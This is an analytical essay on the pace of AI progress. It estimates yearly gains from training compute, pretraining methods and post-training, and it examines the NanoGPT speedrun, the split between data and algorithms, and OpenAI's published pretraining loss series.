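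A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* raised a good objection. Ho and colleagues' data include many models from after 2018, trained with different amounts of compute. If later models were no better than earlier ones of the same size, the fit should have shown no progress. The objection would be decisive with plenty of data, but the commenter concedes that date and compute rise together so closely that the results are very noisy. The fit also uses the same exponents for LSTMs and transformers, so the yearly trend could include some of the transformer's growing advantage.

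The experiments also have a serious weakness in how far they extrapolate. Anson Ho, the 2024 study's first author, points out in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, while the conclusions reach 10^23. In an appendix, Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, and the total gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x. The central estimate there was 3,360x, about half the figure in the main text. LSTMs might also scale better if researchers had spent as many years tuning them as they have spent on transformers.

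Even so, the basic finding that transformers scale better than LSTMs seems solid, since an earlier study of speech models found the same. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) treats this finding as moderate evidence that regulatory limits on algorithmic progress would be ineffective without limits on compute. Developers who kept buying chips would still get more from the methods they already had.

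### Better data or better algorithms

The word "methods" also covers training data. In the formula, a cleaner dataset and an algorithm that learns more from each token have the same effect, because both raise D_eff. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell the two apart. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (August 2025), the researcher Beren Millidge argued that most of the gain came from data. In his view, changes to the networks contributed little from 2022 to 2024, when developers were mainly scaling up models and datasets, and began to matter more only around 2025.

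In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han measured how much compute newer data and newer training recipes each saved. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. They trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. At the largest scale, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

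The two gains overlap. When Patel and Han changed both together, they measured a gain of 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years. Independent gains would have multiplied to about 44x, or 1.9x a year. Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent, which is true of points on the benchmark, where the effects roughly add up, but not of the compute saved.

The result also depends on the test. A 2020 collection called the Pile did much worse than the 2019 one, apparently because it included a lot of patents, computer code and medical papers, which don't help much with everyday questions in English. A test of programming might have reversed the order. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because small models have little room for useless text, while a large model can absorb almost anything. They also think that research on model design has mainly made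 very large training runs possible, for instance by keeping training stable, a benefit that an experiment with small models can't measure.

Savings credited to better data can also come from having more of it. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 by going over a fairly small dataset many times. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, later matched the smallest GPT-2's score on a sentence-completion test using fewer than 10 billion tokens of newer text, while the original probably took about 100 billion. Gundlach thinks much of this tenfold saving came from having enough text to avoid repetition, and guesses that higher quality alone would save 2x to 4x.

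The most detailed argument was about *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, in which Steven Byrnes says he believes that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, total less than 10x, or about 30% a year. As a rough check, he uses Karpathy's nanochat, which matches GPT-2's performance for $73. The original cost about $43,000, almost 600 times as much. Byrnes divides this into 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from learning algorithms, 2.5x from software tuned to the chips and 8x from better data. These factors multiply to 600, but they are guesses, and many other divisions would fit just as well.

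One commenter replied that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only six innovations, while the best open models used dozens of others. Muon, a newer optimizer, might be worth 2x by itself. One of the paper's authors answered that the study stopped in mid-2023, before most of these came into use. The same commenter cited Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, as evidence of better algorithms because it matched two model families from 2023 on a benchmark while using about a tenth of the compute. Byrnes noted that Gopher's training set had about 20 times as much text from books, which could explain the result equally well.

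Byrnes also doubts a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that methods improve about 4x a year. At a constant rate, that would be more than 16,000x in seven years. Some commenters pointed out that Amodei was speaking of the current rate, but Byrnes also suspects double counting. Suppose a company adds chips, its utilisation falls from 60% to 40%, and its engineers then get it back to 60%. The engineers could fairly call this a 1.5x improvement, but anyone who counts the new chips at 60% utilisation has already included it in the growth of physical compute. Figures that the commenter collected support this. Utilisation in large training runs was between 30% and 55% from 2019 to 2025, with no strong trend, even though engineers constantly worked on it.

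Distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one, is especially hard to classify. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of a larger model called BERT with about 3% of the training compute, a saving of more than 30x if the compute used to train BERT is not counted. A developer who already has the best model has nothing better to copy, so distillation mainly helps others catch up.

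Some of the dispute is only about labels. A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that text written by an AI model should count as algorithmic progress, because an algorithm produced it. But whether the gains come from data or algorithms affects what to expect next. Patel and Han note that most of the collections they tested are different selections from the same public crawl of the web, and there is a limit to how much more careful selection can help.

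### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest that holds the data fixed, so it gives an unusually clean record of improvement. Contestants race to train a 124-million-parameter model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a loss of 3.28 on eight H100 chips. The starting point, Karpathy's 2024 code, took 45 minutes. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds), according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems. In May 2026, three Yale students cut it to 81.2 seconds, as one of them describes in *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026).

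Almost all of the gain came from doing less computation. Gundlach estimates that better use of the chips contributed only about 1.1x, so the time is a fair measure of the compute needed.

The overall speedup is 33x in two years, or nearly 6x a year, but much of this came from catching up with existing research. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the time had already fallen to 3 minutes by January 2025. METR finds that nearly all of the first 20 records used ideas from existing research, and that the only new idea was the Muon optimizer. From January 2025 to May 2026 the time fell by a factor of about 2.2, or 1.8x a year. New records now improve the time only very slightly. The Yale students took 0.6 seconds off the previous record after dozens of failed experiments.

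Gundlach treats the starting code as representative of 2019 methods and spreads the gain over the seven years to 2026, which gives about 1.6x a year. This nearly matches the 1.58x a year that the experiments with LSTMs and transformers imply for runs of about 10^18 FLOP. The agreement is partly luck, since for 2019 to 2023, the period that both cover, the experiments imply a total gain of 2.85x and the speedrun implies 6.77x.

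Results from such a small model could understate or overstate the gains at larger scales. Leading developers train with hundreds of millions of times as much compute, and a method that helps mainly at that scale would hardly show up in the contest. But contestants can also tune everything to one model size and one target, and Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has said that some of the tricks probably won't work on larger models. The evidence so far is fairly encouraging. The gains were almost as large in a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2, have adopted Muon.

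### Estimates of the current rate

Recent estimates are mostly higher than 3x a year. In his review for Epoch AI, Ho gives a best guess of about 10x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. This guess includes gains from post-training, which the 2024 study left out. He also reports on several newer studies that mostly measure pretraining, with central estimates from 3x to 20x a year and very wide intervals.

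Many of these estimates use benchmarks instead of loss. The analyst picks a level of ability, finds the models that reached it, and measures how quickly the compute they needed fell. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, takes this approach. Its main estimate is 60x a year, but the median across levels of ability is 16x. The author's overall guess for the following year is 20x, with an interval of 2x to 200x.

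With so few models at each level, one pair can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and took roughly a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year. The method also measures how quickly others can match an ability that some model already has, and distillation makes matching it much easier. Developers may also have trained later models to do well on the benchmarks. These figures therefore probably overstate progress at the frontier.

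A rate of 10x a year is also hard to reconcile with how little the networks have changed. Ho points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so 10x a year would mean a nearly million-fold gain, yet their designs are broadly similar. Ho thinks better data and scale-dependent gains explain much of the difference, but isn't sure they are enough. A more direct comparison implies a lower rate of 2x to 5x a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does far better on a broad test of knowledge.

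For pretraining alone, about 3x a year is still a reasonable central figure, though the exact number is quite uncertain. The 10x estimate also covers post-training, so multiplying it by a separate estimate of post-training gains would count the same progress twice.

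## Gains from reinforcement learning, tools and longer reasoning

Much of the recent improvement in AI models came after pretraining, so pretraining loss doesn't measure it. A common estimate is that these gains multiply effective compute by another factor of 3 each year. There is good evidence that the gains are large but little evidence for the figure of 3, and some of the improvement may be hard to repeat.

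### How models improve after pretraining

In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a developer gives the model problems that a computer can mark, such as a maths question with a known answer or a program that must pass certain tests. Developers can do this on a very large scale because nobody has to write out solutions or grade attempts by hand. Anthropic has several thousand reinforcement learning environments, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026).

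Reinforcement learning works especially well with longer reasoning. A model does about the same amount of computation for every token it writes, so if it has to answer immediately, a hard problem gets no more computation than an easy one. Writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, lets the model do more computation on a hard problem and build on what it has already worked out. Asking a model for the steps helps, but training it with reinforcement learning helps much more, because training strengthens the kinds of reasoning that lead to right answers. Models trained this way are called reasoning models. OpenAI released the first widely used ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

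Tools let a model hand part of its work to other software, such as a calculator, a search engine or a program that runs code. Scaffolding is software that organises the model's work. It might split a task into parts, store notes, and call the model again with the result of the previous step. An AI agent is usually a model with tools and scaffolding.

Pretraining loss registers none of this, though Kaplan considers it useful for forecasting how strong a model will be when pretraining ends.

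### Turning a gain into a compute multiplier

A better score on a maths test and a better score on a coding test are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put such gains into a common unit by asking how much extra training compute would have had the same effect. They call the answer the compute-equivalent gain, and calculate it in four steps:

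1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the improvement.
2. Measure its performance with the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to do equally well.
4. Divide C′ by C.

They ran no experiments of their own, and the papers they drew on rarely included enough models to find C′ exactly, so they could usually set only a lower bound. For example, researchers trained Toolformer, a model with about 6 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine and several other tools. Its original training took about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP. On tests of facts, maths and dates it beat GPT-3, which took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP and had no tools. The tools therefore helped at least as much as increasing the training compute by a factor of 3.1 × 10^23 / 1.5 × 10^22, or about 20. Teaching the model to use them took only about 10^19 FLOP,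 less than 0.1% of the original training compute.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20x on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking for a chain of thought | About 9x on two maths tests | None | Up to 10x |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26x on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200x |
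| LATS, a scaffold that searches through possible actions | Over 10x on a coding test | None | About 80x |
| InstructGPT, trained on human examples and preferences | Over 3,900x at following instructions | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

Each of these gains applies only to certain tasks. Toolformer was no better at translation, even though one of its tools was a translator, and InstructGPT showed no gain on many language tests. More pretraining compute tends to help with almost everything, so a 20x gain on one test doesn't make a model as good overall as one trained with 20 times the compute. The method gives no number for some tasks, such as carrying out a chemistry experiment, because a language model without a scaffold can't do them however much compute goes into training it. Davidson and colleagues didn't know how far the gains add up when developers combine several techniques.

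The last column matters because a larger model also takes more compute to run. Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better on the two maths tests with a chain of thought than the 540-billion-parameter version did without one. The larger model needs about nine times as much compute per token, but the smaller one writes up to ten times as many tokens, so the two take about the same compute to run and all of the saving is in training. Toolformer does much better on this measure, since it also takes far less compute to run than GPT-3. Picking the best of 100 answers does worse, because it takes 200 times as much compute to run for a gain that might be only 26x.

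None of these figures is an annual rate. The often-quoted 3x a year comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, where MacAskill and Moorhouse attribute it to an informal estimate by Anthropic. They multiply it by growth of over 10x a year from training compute and pretraining methods to get more than 30x a year for the best models. They are fairly cautious about the 3x figure and leave it out of their main estimate, which is that AI research effort would grow 25x a year.

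Their comparison of GPT-2 with GPT-4 implies a similar rate. They estimate that effective compute grew between 100,000-fold and a million-fold over those four years from pretraining, and nearly ten million-fold once later improvements are included. The later improvements would then account for a factor of 10 to 100, or 1.8x to 3.2x a year. But this is another rough judgement by the same people, so it adds little support.

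### Models with equal loss and different scores

Kaplan's December 2026 post compares the pretraining loss of several models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, accounting for differences in their difficulty. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Kaplan's figures below are taken from IT之家's Chinese news report on the post, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, and appear next to Epoch AI's public scores.

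| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's score | Epoch's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Claude models | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 141.8 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

The two sets of scores differ by at most about two points, so the pattern doesn't depend on how Anthropic calculates its index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, explains that the losses of Claude and GPT models aren't comparable because each company measures loss on its own code.

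The score rose by about 15 points from GPT-4o to o1, with no change in loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o, but scored only 10 points higher. If developers had agreed to a limit on loss alone, GPT-4.5 would have reached it before the more capable o3.

Davidson and colleagues' method gives a rough multiplier for o1's gain from reasoning. Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5 took ten times as much compute as GPT-4. If GPT-4o took about as much as GPT-4, then GPT-4.5 fell short of o1 despite using about ten times GPT-4o's compute, so the gain from reasoning was more than 10x. This lower bound is more conservative because GPT-4.5 came out nine months after GPT-4o and presumably used better methods. The bound is close to Epoch's separate estimate of a tenfold saving in pretraining compute.

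Two models with equal loss may still have been pretrained differently, and reinforcement learning may not account for the whole difference between them. DeepSeek provides a cleaner comparison, because it published how it built its reasoning model R1 on the same pretrained network as DeepSeek-V3. Epoch scores V3 at 133.1 and R1, released less than four weeks later, at 139.7. Before reasoning models, the best models took about a year to improve by that much.

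The size of the gain still depends on the task. GPT-4.5 scored higher than Claude 3.6 Sonnet on both versions of the index, but OpenAI apparently thought it was worse at coding, according to Epoch analyst Josh You, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Developers had put a lot of effort into training models to code, and a much larger pretraining run couldn't substitute for that effort.

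### Faster progress since reasoning models

According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The slower trend runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and the faster one from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Reasoning also brought an immediate jump, with the trend line for reasoning models starting almost 5 points above the other in September 2024.

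The points are arbitrary units, so only the change in pace is meaningful on its own. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. On that conversion, the time horizon's doubling time fell from 10 months to about 4.

Scores for Meta's Llama models give a rough way to convert points into compute. Meta trained the models within each generation on about the same amount of text, so their compute rises in proportion to their size. In the Llama 2 generation, the model with 70 billion parameters scored 15 points more than the one with 7 billion. In the Llama 3.1 generation, going from 8 to 405 billion parameters added about 14 points, or 8 points for each tenfold increase in compute. At these rates, the 8 extra points a year since reasoning models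 would equal a yearly increase in compute of between 3.4x and 10x. This estimate is very loose, because the scores of small models are uncertain by several points and a point near today's frontier may take more compute than it did for Llama. Still, it suggests that 3x a year is a modest figure for the period since 2024, at least on the tasks the index covers.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each curve predicted later results. Three measures showed strong evidence that progress had sped up: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's time horizon and an index of maths benchmarks. For all three, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. These measures rely heavily on maths and programming tasks,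 which may not be typical because computers can check the answers easily and reinforcement learning works best on them.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It tests how well models write code for unusual machine-learning problems, with only five attempts and no outside tools. Developers haven't focused on training models to work under such tight limits. The WeirdML data covers only about a year before reasoning models, though, so a real acceleration could have gone undetected.

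Epoch also can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of other changes that came at about the same time, especially the growing use of inference compute. It counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the steeper line also reflects any other improvements since then, including those in pretraining.

### Whether the gain can continue

Part of the acceleration may be a one-time catch-up. Post-training compute started at about 1% of pretraining compute. At the pace Epoch cites, tenfold every four months or a thousandfold a year, it would catch up in eight months. After that, it can't keep growing much faster than the total compute for a training run, which grows about 5x a year.

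The slowdown could be severe. If every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute improves a model by the same amount, increasing compute a thousandfold a year brings three such improvements a year, while increasing it 5x a year brings only 0.7. Better reinforcement learning methods could make up some of the difference, as better methods did for pretraining.

The ECI trend shows no clear sign of such a slowdown so far. Scores stayed close to a straight line for the 21 months to June 2026. At the start of September, the highest score in Epoch's data was still Claude Fable 5's 162.5, while the trend line had reached about 165, but a gap of that size is within the normal scatter. A slowdown in reinforcement learning could also be hard to see, because better pretraining may have contributed more of the gains in scores since early 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall again.

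Alternatively, each company may get the speed-up once, at a different time. In a 2026 LessWrong post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist argued that the acceleration of 2024 came from OpenAI's models, which then dominated the frontier. Anthropic's models showed no change in pace that year, but their rate of improvement also roughly doubled in late 2025. Some people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents helping with its research. nostalgebraist points out that nobody explained OpenAI's speed-up that way, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough, and suspects that Anthropic simply began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later.

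Data for a single company are sparse and noisy, so this is hard to confirm. If it's right, the industry's trend since 2024 combines two separate speed-ups, and a third would need a new cause. Both companies have kept up their faster pace, so it wouldn't mean that progress is about to slow down.

### The cost of longer answers

Longer reasoning raises the cost of inference, which recurs with every use. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning has helped largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs. If so, much of the gain must be paid for each time a model is used, and developers can lengthen outputs only so far before AI costs more than the people it would replace. A company with a fixed number of chips can complete only a tenth as many tasks if its model writes ten times as much for each one.

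In a reply to Ord, Epoch AI accepts that newly possible tasks often need many steps and so have high inference costs. But it argues that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly, so a task that is barely affordable with this year's best model may be cheap with next year's.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* makes a different objection to Ord's argument. Models may be using more compute because they are doing larger tasks, which would also cost more if people did them. Suppose a person charges $100 for a one-hour task and a model does it for $5. A later model does a ten-hour task for $50, when a person would charge $1,000. The model's cost has risen tenfold but is still 5% of the human cost, so the increase doesn't bring AI closer to being uneconomic. An increase from $5 to $50 for the same one-hour task would.

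Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suspects that most AI progress in 2025 did not rely on spending much more on compute relative to the cost of human labour. It thinks some results, such as gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, probably did. Its charts use invented numbers, so this is an informed guess.

The difference between the two cases grows quickly. Redwood Research gives an example of poor but still useful returns, in which a model needs eight times the inference compute to handle tasks twice as long. The human cost doubles, so the ratio of the model's cost to the human cost quadruples. A model that starts at 1% of the human cost would reach 64% after three doublings of task length, and a fourth would make it more expensive than a person. One commenter suggested checking whether the inference cost of the tasks in METR's tests is doubling faster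 than their length.

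## The combined growth rate of effective compute

Training compute for the largest models has grown 4.5x to 5x a year, and better pretraining methods have cut the compute needed to reach a given loss about threefold a year. Effective compute has therefore grown roughly 13x to 15x a year. Another 3x a year from post-training would bring the total to between 40x and 45x. Effective compute doubles every three months at 15x a year and about every two months at 45x.

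### Low, central and high cases

Each of the three factors is uncertain, and multiplying them also multiplies their errors. The table combines a low, a central and a high value for each factor.

| Annual growth factor | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5x | 5x | 5.5x |
| Pretraining methods | 1.6x | 3x | 6x |
| **Product for pretraining** | **5.6x** | **15x** | **33x** |
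| Post-training | 1.8x | 3x | 6x |
| **Product with post-training** | **10x** | **45x** | **about 200x** |

The low value for training compute is close to Nesov's guess for Anthropic's largest models, and the high value is close to Epoch AI's rate for the ten largest models since 2010. For pretraining methods, the low value of 1.6x comes from the experiments with small models, and the high value of 6x is near the top of Ho and colleagues' interval. The post-training values are the least certain. The low value comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse's comparison of GPT-2 with GPT-4, and the high value is the middle of the range implied by the scores of Meta's Llama models.

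Over five years, the low case multiplies effective compute by about 100,000 and the high case by about 300 billion. But all three factors are unlikely to be at the same end of their ranges. If the errors are independent, the usual way to combine them is to square each factor's logarithmic distance from its central value, add the squares and take the square root. That narrows the range to 19x to 120x a year with post-training, and 7x to 30x a year for pretraining alone.

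Some errors also offset each other. If analysts underestimate how much compute a secretive developer used, they will put the growth of physical compute too low and attribute too much of the model's performance to better methods. The product of the two can still be about right. Ho's guess is that all improvements in methods, including post-training, contribute 10x a year. Multiplied by 5x from compute, this gives a similar total of 50x a year, and Ho's 80% interval gives 10x to 250x. This is only weak confirmation, since both calculations draw on much of the same research.

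### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

According to OpenAI, GPT-2, released in 2019, was arguably the first model that could consistently write a coherent paragraph. GPT-4, released four years later, could reason productively through a problem step by step. Effective training compute grew by a factor of roughly 10^5 to 10^6 between the two.

Physical compute accounts for most of that. Transformer calculates that 10^27 FLOP would be enough to repeat GPT-2's training a million times, so GPT-2 took about 10^21 FLOP. The rule of thumb that training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens gives nearly the same answer. The full GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, and if it read about 100 billion tokens, as the smallest version probably did, its training took 9 × 10^20 FLOP.

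For GPT-4, Transformer cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI used around 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can do up to 312 trillion operations a second. Assuming a utilisation of one third, which is at the low end of the normal range, 95 days of training comes to

25,000 × (95 × 86,400) × (3.12 × 10^14) × 1/3 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

This matches Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 and is about 21,000 times GPT-2's compute. If methods improved 1.6x a year, they multiplied that gain by 6.6 over four years, so effective compute grew about 140,000-fold. If they improved 3x a year, they multiplied it by 81, and effective compute grew about 1.7 million-fold.

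These totals equal 19x and 36x a year, both faster than the central estimate of 15x. The difference comes from physical compute, which grew 12x a year between the two models. GPT-2 was small for its time, and language models were still catching up with the largest models of other kinds, so it would be a mistake to project these annual rates forward.

### When multiplying counts growth twice

Multiplying the factors assumes that methods would have improved just as much if compute had grown more slowly. That isn't true of methods whose savings grow with the size of the training run. For these, algorithmic efficiency can be written as

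A = B · C^s

where B is the part that improves through research alone and s measures how quickly the savings grow with scale. Effective compute is A × C, so it equals B · C^(1+s). Physical compute now enters the formula twice, once directly and once through the efficiency of the method.

The transformer's advantage over the older LSTM networks grows with training compute, C, as about C^0.39. If a developer trains a transformer with 1,000 times the compute of an earlier one and uses no new ideas, its advantage over an LSTM grows about 15-fold, so effective compute measured against LSTMs grows about 15,000-fold. An LSTM would need about 15,000 times as much compute to match the new transformer as to match the earlier one.

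Putting the 15,000 into a scaling law fitted to transformers counts their better use of scale twice, because the law already includes it. With the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues found for transformers, 1,000 times the compute cuts the reducible part of the loss by 47%. Using 15,000 instead overstates the cut as 59%.

A forecast can go wrong in the same way. If the 3x a year from methods includes the 63% a year that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to larger training runs, research alone contributes 3/1.63, or about 1.8x. If a developer's largest run then stopped growing, its effective compute would rise 1.8x a year, not 3x. If physical compute instead grew only 2x a year, multiplying 2x by 3x would give 6x, but allowing for the smaller gain from scale gives a little under 5x.

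Part of the 5x a year from physical compute may also depend on better methods, a contribution that measurements of efficiency leave out. If research on model design mainly made larger training runs possible, as Patel and Han think, then without that research developers could have bought the same chips but gained much less from them.

Post-training causes another overlap because training compute includes reinforcement learning. If a developer uses more compute for reinforcement learning and the model improves, the added compute raises the compute factor and the improvement raises the post-training factor. This hardly mattered when post-training used about 1% as much compute as pretraining, but it matters more as the two become similar in size. Some of the post-training gain also comes from longer answers, which use inference compute. For these reasons, the 45x figure is much less reliable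 than the 15x figure.

### OpenAI's loss series

Pretraining loss can be used to test the 15x figure, because in the scaling law it depends on physical compute and efficiency only through their product. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of 13 models, all measured on the same text from OpenAI's code. The table combines figures from his post with others that IT之家 reported from Kaplan's reply.

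| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | About 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | About 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | About 0.902 |
| Newest models | Late 2026 | Below 0.8 |
| Model that began solving open problems in mathematics | 2026 | About 0.76 |

OpenAI chose code prediction because that is the test it relies on most to judge its own pretraining. It left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because their training data make code prediction a poor guide to their general ability.

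*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two connected straight lines to the series. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased OpenAI model.

The slow line fits the early years poorly. At 0.022 a year, loss would have fallen by about 0.08 between 2022 and early 2026, but it fell that much between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone. After GPT-4, loss hardly changed for almost three years, except in GPT-4.5. The steep line covers less than a year of releases, so a few more models could change its slope considerably.

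The break may also reflect when OpenAI's improvements arrived more than how fast research was going. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw thinks OpenAI then used accumulated computing power to train one or more larger models within five or six months, which is long enough if the largest runs take three or four months.

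That account fits OpenAI's explanation, which is mostly long-term investment in research and compute, and to a lesser extent automation. If that account is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide to the underlying pace than either line. Loss fell from 0.91 in March 2023 to 0.76 by November 2026, or about 0.04 a year, which is roughly twice METR's slow rate and a quarter of its fast one.

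### Whether the curve is an artefact

Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could come from how OpenAI measured loss. Developers have put more effort into coding, and newer models train on more code. Training on more code makes a model better at predicting code, even if it is no better at anything else. Some of the fall in loss since early 2026 could therefore reflect a change in training data that helps on this particular test.

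In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov tested how much the choice of text matters for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Ivanov took the pretrained networks behind 19 reasoning models and measured their losses on web pages, code and a mixture of other text, all newer than the models' training data. The three sets of losses were strongly correlated, and using one instead of another barely changed the relationship between loss and ability.

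This makes Ord's explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Each of Ivanov's three sets combined several datasets, and the correlations between single datasets were sometimes weaker. OpenAI used a single codebase, and Mowshowitz notes that the amount of text it held out for the test is small. A change in one company's training data could also affect its own series without affecting a comparison across many developers.

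With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same code and got a loss of 0.819, close to that of the pretrained network behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies use the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, so the scores are comparable. A second developer has now gone well below the level where OpenAI's models stayed until 2025, so a quirk of OpenAI's training is unlikely to explain the drop. However, both companies may have added more code to their training data, so Microsoft's score doesn't settle Ord's point.

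The tokenizer could have distorted the earlier part of the curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and GPT-4o used one with about 200,000. A larger vocabulary splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. If the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens, the loss of a model that predicted the text equally well would rise from 0.86 to about 0.90.

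OpenAI may have corrected for this. If it didn't, there was more progress after GPT-4 than the flat stretch shows, and the contrast with 2026 is smaller than METR's factor of seven. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggests that companies with different tokenizers report bits per byte, which divides the total error by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens.

### Converting loss into effective compute

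Even a perfectly measured loss is hard to turn into effective compute. Rearranging the scaling law gives the growth in effective compute between two models with losses L₁ and L₂:

growth = ((L₁ − E)/(L₂ − E))^(1/a)

OpenAI doesn't know the floor E for this text, and the exponent a is uncertain too. The table shows what a fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would mean for several plausible combinations of E and a.

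| Floor E | a = 0.10 | a = 0.15 | a = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14x | 6x | 4x |
| 0.5 | 74x | 18x | 9x |
| 0.6 | 540x | 66x | 23x |

With an exponent of 0.15, the same fall could mean growth of 6x, 18x or 66x, depending on the loss floor, E. A higher floor leaves less reducible loss, so the same fall removes a larger share of it. The share is 23% if E is 0.3 and 47% if E is 0.6.

How long the growth took matters just as much. OpenAI's loss was still about 0.90 in December 2025, so if all the growth came in the following year, the middle column gives 6x to 66x a year, which includes the central estimate of 15x. Spread over the whole time since GPT-4, the same growth is only 1.6x to 3.1x a year.

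Growth at 15x a year since GPT-4 would have multiplied effective compute by about 20,000. With an exponent a of 0.15, that could reduce the loss from 0.90 to 0.76 only if the loss floor E were about 0.72. But Pachocki expects new abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, which are below that floor. A smaller exponent could remove the contradiction, but no choice of E and a makes steady growth produce a loss curve that stays flat for almost three years and then drops steeply. So 15x a year can at best be a long-run average for the models OpenAI actually trained.

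Under this conversion, METR's factor of seven means that the doubling time of effective compute is seven times shorter on the fast line than on the slow line. For a small change in loss, the logarithmic growth rate of effective compute is the yearly fall in loss divided by a(L − E). With L at 0.90, E at 0.5 and a at 0.15, effective compute grows about 1.4x a year on the slow line and about 13x on the fast line, so the annual growth factors differ by more than nine times. Other values of E would change both growth factors.

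GPT-4.5 is a reason to doubt that one scaling law fits the whole series. If it took about ten times as much compute as GPT-4o, that increase lowered the loss by only 0.028. The loss later fell by 0.14, five times as much. In a scaling law, each further drop of the same size requires multiplying compute by at least as much as the one before, so the later fall would have required effective compute to grow at least 10^5-fold in a year, which OpenAI can't have achieved.

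GPT-4.5 may have gotten unusually little from its compute, which would fit gw's account of OpenAI's trouble with pretraining. Alternatively, something besides effective compute may have lowered the later losses. More code in the training data would have that effect, so the comparison somewhat supports Ord's worry.

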